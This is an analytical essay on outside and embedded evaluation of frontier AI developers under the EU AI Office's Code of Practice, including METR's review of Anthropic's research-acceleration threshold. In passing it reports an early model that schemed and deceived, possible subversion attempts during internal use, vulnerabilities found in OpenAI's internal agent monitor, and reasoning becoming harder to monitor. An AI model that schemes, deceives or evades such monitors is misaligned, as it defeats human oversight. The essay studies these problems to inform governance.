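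Companies can have safety reasons as well as commercial ones for keeping information secret. If a report described a training method that made models much more capable, other developers could copy it, and the people most worried about the speed of AI progress would regret that most. Anthropic says it uses outside evaluators partly because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of that material, the company says, would help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive details about computing and training, so it lets outsiders examine the material and report their conclusions.

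The harder problem is that the information companies want to keep secret is often also the safety evidence. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, to judge whether training gave a model an incentive to deceive, an evaluator has to know how the company rewarded the model, which is information a competitor would also want.

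Charnock and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce leaks without restricting the findings. Evaluators can use company devices, leave their notes for review before going home, and work away from teams not involved in the assessment. They can also agree to a cooling-off period before joining a competitor, just as some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. An evaluator under such a rule could in some respects be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival directly.

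Some of the measures Reuters reported would have greater drawbacks. One is to have employees watch the embedded teams at work, which would discourage staff from speaking frankly. Another is to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This is sensible for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would prevent METR from working with both Anthropic and OpenAI at once, and few other groups could take its place.

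Hosting evaluators also creates a legal risk for companies. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a plaintiff might similarly obtain an embedded evaluator's records. As long as embedding is voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing to host evaluators, which is an argument for making it compulsory.

### Access, evidence and capture

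Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states one objection in its title. Cotra gives reasons to take it seriously. She describes the science of loss-of-control risk as being at an early stage, with no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. If a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or only better at the benchmark.

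Full access alone would not let evaluators reliably check Apollo's third statement, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If models had attempted it in 20 of 10 million internal sessions, evaluators who read 10,000 sessions chosen at random would have only about a 2 per cent chance of finding even one of the 20. They could instead have an AI system search all 10 million, but the result would then depend on how well that system recognises subversion, which is part of what the evaluators came to find out.

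This is a reason to be modest about embedded assessments, but not to prefer remote ones, which face the same problem with less information. Having several organisations at each company, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends, would help a little, because two teams with different methods are less likely to miss the same thing. OpenAI has chosen four groups, although their assignments only partly overlap.

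Others worry that evaluators who work inside a company will come to share its views. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company and too small, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He suggests that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

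The Forum's conditions address ownership, business ties and payment, but not friendship. Their rules on disclosing and mitigating conflicts could cover it if evaluators applied them strictly. Rotating people would help more. If each METR employee left Anthropic after a year, fewer would grow attached to the company, but METR would keep having to replace people who knew where to look. Employees with a worry are also more likely to confide in an evaluator they know. Korbak and his colleagues fear that OpenAI's staff and outside evaluators will have too little contact, while Gyges fears that Anthropic's have too much.

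The developer's power to choose its evaluators is the problem the Forum's letter addresses least. The letter describes the qualities evaluators should have but leaves the company to select them. Vetting individual evaluators is not unusual. Countries can object to particular nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets, but they can't replace the agency with another one. OpenAI, by contrast, chooses the organisation and approves its staff.

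Judged by the letter's conditions, Anthropic's arrangement does well on access and less well on redactions. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce meets the conditions on payment and on communication with the board, since Transluce can take concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee, but it falls well short on access. Transluce's chief executive and two of its other leaders signed the letter, and the organisation chairs the Forum. It still accepted less than the minimum, which shows how little bargaining power evaluators have when a company can decline to host them. Transluce has, however, been candid about the terms.

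### The AI Office and Appendix 3.5

On 27 November the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. In the call, the European Commission defines these evaluations much as Charnock and colleagues do, but adds that the work must extend over a long period. Applicants must submit a proposal for conducting such evaluations. The Office will use the proposals to select participants and will combine the proposals into a document for discussion.

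Its questions cover most of the disputes of the autumn:

- **Qualifications.** What should embedded evaluators need beyond the criteria for other outside evaluators? How can they get credit for confidential work? Should a regulator grade them publicly?
- **Access.** Should evaluators see internal-only models, training data, monitoring systems and incident records? How long should they stay, and who settles disputes about widening the scope?
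- **Publication.** What may evaluators publish about their findings and the access they were refused? On what grounds may a developer redact or delay a report, and for how long? How should the report mark what is missing?

The Office also asks which systemic risks suit this method, and whether evaluators should rotate or observe cooling-off periods. On delays, it could start from the Code's 30-business-day limit, which currently protects only people who test models already on the market.

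Work by embedded evaluators could satisfy Appendix 3.5, but the current agreements would satisfy it only in part. An embedded team that tested the final version of a model for loss of control could meet the external evaluation requirement for that risk. Reviewing the company's monitoring logs or internal tests would not be enough, because in neither case does the outside team evaluate the model.

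OpenAI's initial assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so they mainly concern loss of control. OpenAI would still need outside evaluators for biological, cyber and manipulation risks, unless an exception applied. The assessments could also be out of date by the time a model is released. If METR studied a training run in December and OpenAI released a model from that run in March after further training, METR's results would describe an earlier version. OpenAI would have to show that the results still held, or have someone test the new version.

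Working in the developer's offices shouldn't disqualify an evaluator, since the Code allows developers to provide access on their own premises after release. But a company laptop that logs everything would conflict with the Code's ban on storing evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. Embedded evaluators would have to either give permission, which could expose their private tests, or negotiate for a machine that records less.

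Appendix 3.5 does not currently require developers to embed evaluators, and a developer can comply by giving them adequate remote access. That could change, because the Code often measures adequacy against the state of the art, and the AI Office wants to use the workshop to discuss the state of the art in embedded evaluations. If the AI Office concluded that nobody can properly assess loss of control from outside a company, a signatory that offered evaluators only an online interface would find it harder to argue that their access was adequate for that risk.

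## Whether findings change decisions

Under the Code, an outside evaluator who finds a serious flaw can't stop a release. The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, then tells the AI Office whether the evaluator's findings affected the decision. The finding changes the outcome only if the developer accepts it or the AI Office presses the developer to act on it.

### What the Code does with a finding

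Under Commitment 4, the developer decides whether to proceed. It compares the model's risks with the tiers in its own framework, allowing a safety margin, and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, the European Commission's text requires it to add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The evaluator's work appears in two parts of the Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the developer describes how it decided to proceed, including whether and how the evaluator's input informed the decision. Under Measure 7.4, the developer attaches any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, without having to endorse them.

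The developer has to attach an evaluator's report only if it is "available". If the evaluator presented its results on a call, or its written report is due a month after the launch, the developer has nothing to attach, and the AI Office has only the developer's description of what the evaluator found.

The tiers give evaluators some leverage. Suppose a framework places a model in the high tier for biological risk if at least three in ten novices can use it to produce a workable laboratory plan. Two in ten succeed in the developer's test, but seven in ten succeed in the outside team's. The developer must either apply its high-tier safeguards or explain to the AI Office, with the outside report attached, why the result is wrong. If the evaluator had only called the model's help "concerning", the developer could much more easily have kept the model out of the high tier. Evaluators should therefore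 ask for the tier definitions before they design their tests.

The evaluator loses this leverage if it thinks the tier itself is badly defined, because no clause obliges the developer to answer that objection. The developer also doesn't have to explain in advance, in its framework, how evaluators' findings will influence release decisions. Measure 1.1 requires such an explanation for input from governments and other outsiders, but expressly excludes the results of independent external evaluations.

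### Should evaluators have a veto?

There are good reasons to leave the decision with the developer. An evaluator who tests for one risk doesn't know how the model performs on the others. Tests also go wrong. If a developer needed approval from a separate evaluator for each of the four compulsory risks, and each evaluator wrongly objected to 10 per cent of safe models, together they would block about 34 per cent of safe releases (1 − 0.9^4), assuming their errors were independent. Evaluators would also have a regulator's power without its legal duties, and developers would have even more reason to hire lenient ones.

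A developer loses money if a launch is delayed, so it is a poor judge of evidence that supports a delay. The US bank supervisors' 2011 guidance restricted the use of deficient models rather than relying on goodwill.

A temporary hold would be a compromise. If an evaluator objected, a second team would check the result within, say, two weeks, and the release would be delayed further only if that team also objected. In the example, this would cut the share of safe models delayed beyond the check to about 4 per cent (1 − 0.99^4), if the two teams' errors were independent. But teams that use the same methods would often make the same errors, and a second team might be hard to find.

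A duty to answer objections, like the one in the Code's second draft, would be less burdensome. The developer's right to decide is much easier to defend than its freedom to leave a serious objection unanswered.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best-documented dispute between an outside evaluator and a developer is METR's with Anthropic in autumn 2026. It arose under Anthropic's own policy. METR studied the company's pace of research without testing any unreleased models, so the work would not count as a model evaluation under Appendix 3.5. But METR could compare a public safety claim with the private evidence behind it, which few outsiders get to do.

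The dispute concerned a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. If AI greatly speeds up the work of building better AI, models may become more capable faster than a company can make them safe. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace in one year. It must also be plausible that AI's contribution to research accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and likely that the trend will lead to still greater acceleration. Anthropic sets this threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated version among the changes since the previous report.

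The public version of the August report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with 1.97, but it did not show how close the company was to its threshold.

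METR's criticism was limited. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. Its evaluators thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

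METR published this review on 5 November together with a broader assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It measured progress mainly with an index that combines many benchmarks:

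| Estimate of Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025 | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

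These estimates can't settle whether Anthropic had met its threshold. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy also uses the fastest sustained progress Anthropic made without much help from AI. If that was 20 per cent faster than METR's average, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. But Cotra (2026), who works at METR and took no part in the project, read the public report and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already.

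Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of research bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion.

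### What led Anthropic to declare the threshold met

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The company's earlier filings make it less clear that METR forced the admission. Zinner compared the successive versions of Anthropic's share prospectus.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic publishes its risk report |
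| 12 August to 29 October | METR carries out its assessment |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus warns that it may recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | An amended version adds that this has happened before, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its review |
| 9 November | The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 states that this model has not met the threshold, with some uncertainty |
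| 10 November | A second amendment states that Anthropic has met it |

Anthropic had therefore warned investors three days before METR published anything. The reason it gave on 10 November also differs from METR's main evidence. Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models, while METR's published estimates mostly concern past progress. Because Anthropic relied on expected progress, it could meet the threshold a day after saying that its newest model had not.

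METR may still have influenced the decision before publication. Its staff had been questioning Anthropic's researchers since August, and the company had to read METR's text to redact it. But McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so Anthropic might have reached the same view unaided. A company preparing to sell shares also has reason to disclose important risks before someone else does. Only internal drafts or an explicit statement from Anthropic could show how much METR contributed.

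Meeting the threshold had few immediate consequences. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped its safety research. Under the current policy, Anthropic should record critical development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and assess models' alignment more systematically. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. METR may have hastened a disclosure, but there is no public sign that its findings changed the release of a model.

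### Changes that followed outside findings

An earlier case came closer to a release decision. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it internally or publicly. Anthropic disclosed this advice in the model's system card that May and released a later version, which it said was less ready to follow harmful instructions. Although the advice came before the change, companies normally keep training early versions, so Anthropic would probably not have released this one even if Apollo had never tested it.

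Outside findings may affect safeguards more directly. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the live system, although METR hasn't verified this. The evaluators' findings plausibly led to these patches, but OpenAI may have found some of the vulnerabilities itself.

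Evaluators have also changed what companies write about their models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence, including its own tests, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR (2026) also reviewed two versions of a report on the model's sabotage risk, dated 11 February and 3 March.

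A better report helps the next reviewer even if the model stays the same. But a developer can fix a weak argument much more easily than a dangerous model, so revised reports are poor evidence that an evaluator could delay a launch.

Governments seem to have had more effect on releases. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their latest models after cybersecurity reviews by the Trump administration, according to Iran Herald's *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review*. A government can pressure a company in ways a small evaluator cannot, so this case is weak evidence of what Apollo or METR could achieve.

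### Releases without a firm answer

Developers have also released models while outsiders' questions remained open. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of information from Anthropic. Anthropic released the model in June.

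For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, which is longer than the known access periods of 2025 but half the 20 the Code gives as an example. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Apollo's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had left a similar uncertainty in 2025.

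None of these evaluators is known to have advised against release, so Anthropic does not appear to have overridden them. It went ahead with the release even though the outside evidence could not rule out the problem they were looking for. Under the Code, this uncertainty should lead to a wider safety margin, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

Some reviews arrive too late to affect a launch. METR's review of the February report came out on 8 May, when Opus 4.6 was already in use. Its review of the August report came out almost five months after the release of Mythos 5, one of the models the report covered. Late reviews can still lead to new restrictions, but by then customers have built products on the model and the developer has more to lose by restricting it.

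A developer may also release a model despite its own unwelcome findings. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after finding that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. That decision may have been reasonable, but an outside evaluator with the same finding could not have counted on the finding to stop the release.

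There appears to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 in which a developer released a model against an outside evaluator's explicit advice. But evaluators seldom give such advice. They usually report what they measured and leave the developer to decide what to do.

### Why these cases don't give a success rate

We can't tell from the public cases how often developers act on serious findings, because developers and evaluators choose which cases to publish. A company that fixed a problem has more reason to talk about it than one that ignored it. Suppose outsiders made 20 serious findings in a year. Developers acted on eight and disclosed six of them. They ignored the other 12, of which two became public. The public record would show action in six cases out of eight, or 75 per cent, when the true rate was 40 per cent.

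The bias could also run the other way if evaluators complained publicly whenever a company ignored them but kept quiet about problems it fixed. A change after an evaluation also doesn't prove that the evaluator caused it, as the Opus 4 case shows. Some of the benefit of evaluation never appears as a finding, because a developer that expects a strict evaluator may fix its filter before the test begins.

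The AI Office would have better evidence if Model Reports listed each serious outside finding, the date the developer received it and what the developer did. The Office could then calculate how often developers acted after receiving a finding and before release. This would not prove that the findings caused developers to act, but the list would include the findings that developers rejected.

### The Commission's powers

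Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers to act on an evaluator's findings. It can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act, and evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can request measures from the developer such as new safeguards, restrictions on the model or its withdrawal from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover.

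Suppose an evaluator reports that it broke a biology filter in two days, and the developer launches the model anyway. The AI Office could ask for the filter's test records, have its own experts repeat the attack, and require the developer to fix the filter or restrict the model. A developer that expected this would take the evaluator's report more seriously. But the Office doesn't approve models before launch, and the full Model Report may reach it three weeks afterward.

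Whether findings change decisions depends largely on whether anyone at the AI Office has time to read the report. The unit responsible for evaluations has 36 people, according to Stan. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100, with higher pay and faster hiring to compete for technical experts.

METR's work at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. By that rough measure, one review of the same size for each of 20 new models a year would take about 11 of the unit's 36 people, which is feasible. Reviewing each model separately for each of the four compulsory risks would take about 42 people, more than the whole unit, which also has other work. The Office will therefore have to choose its cases, and a critical report from an outside evaluator is a good reason to choose one.

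The Commission began with the AI Office's information requests of 24 August. Public accounts of them, such as Mätzler's, don't show whether any question concerned outside evaluators. If none did, the Office could still ask each developer which evaluators it used, what they found and what it changed as a result.

Martino Lena would go further and have the Office publish a list of the points at which developers make value judgements, so that developers would have to disclose and explain each judgement. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This was cautious because it risks overstating the danger, but another developer might count the same refusal as a failure and report a lower score. A common list would help the Office notice such differences. However, it would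 also give the Office's small staff more to read, and disclosure alone would not oblige a developer to defend its choices against an evaluator's objections.

Evaluators also need a reliable way to reach the Office. The Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on the models, but Mätzler mentions no channel for outside evaluators. Some evaluators already have contacts at the Office, and METR gives it technical assistance, but an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement may not feel free to tell the Office what a developer left out of its Model Report. To address this, the Office could ask developers to let evaluators send their full findings directly to the Office, before the developer edits or redacts them.
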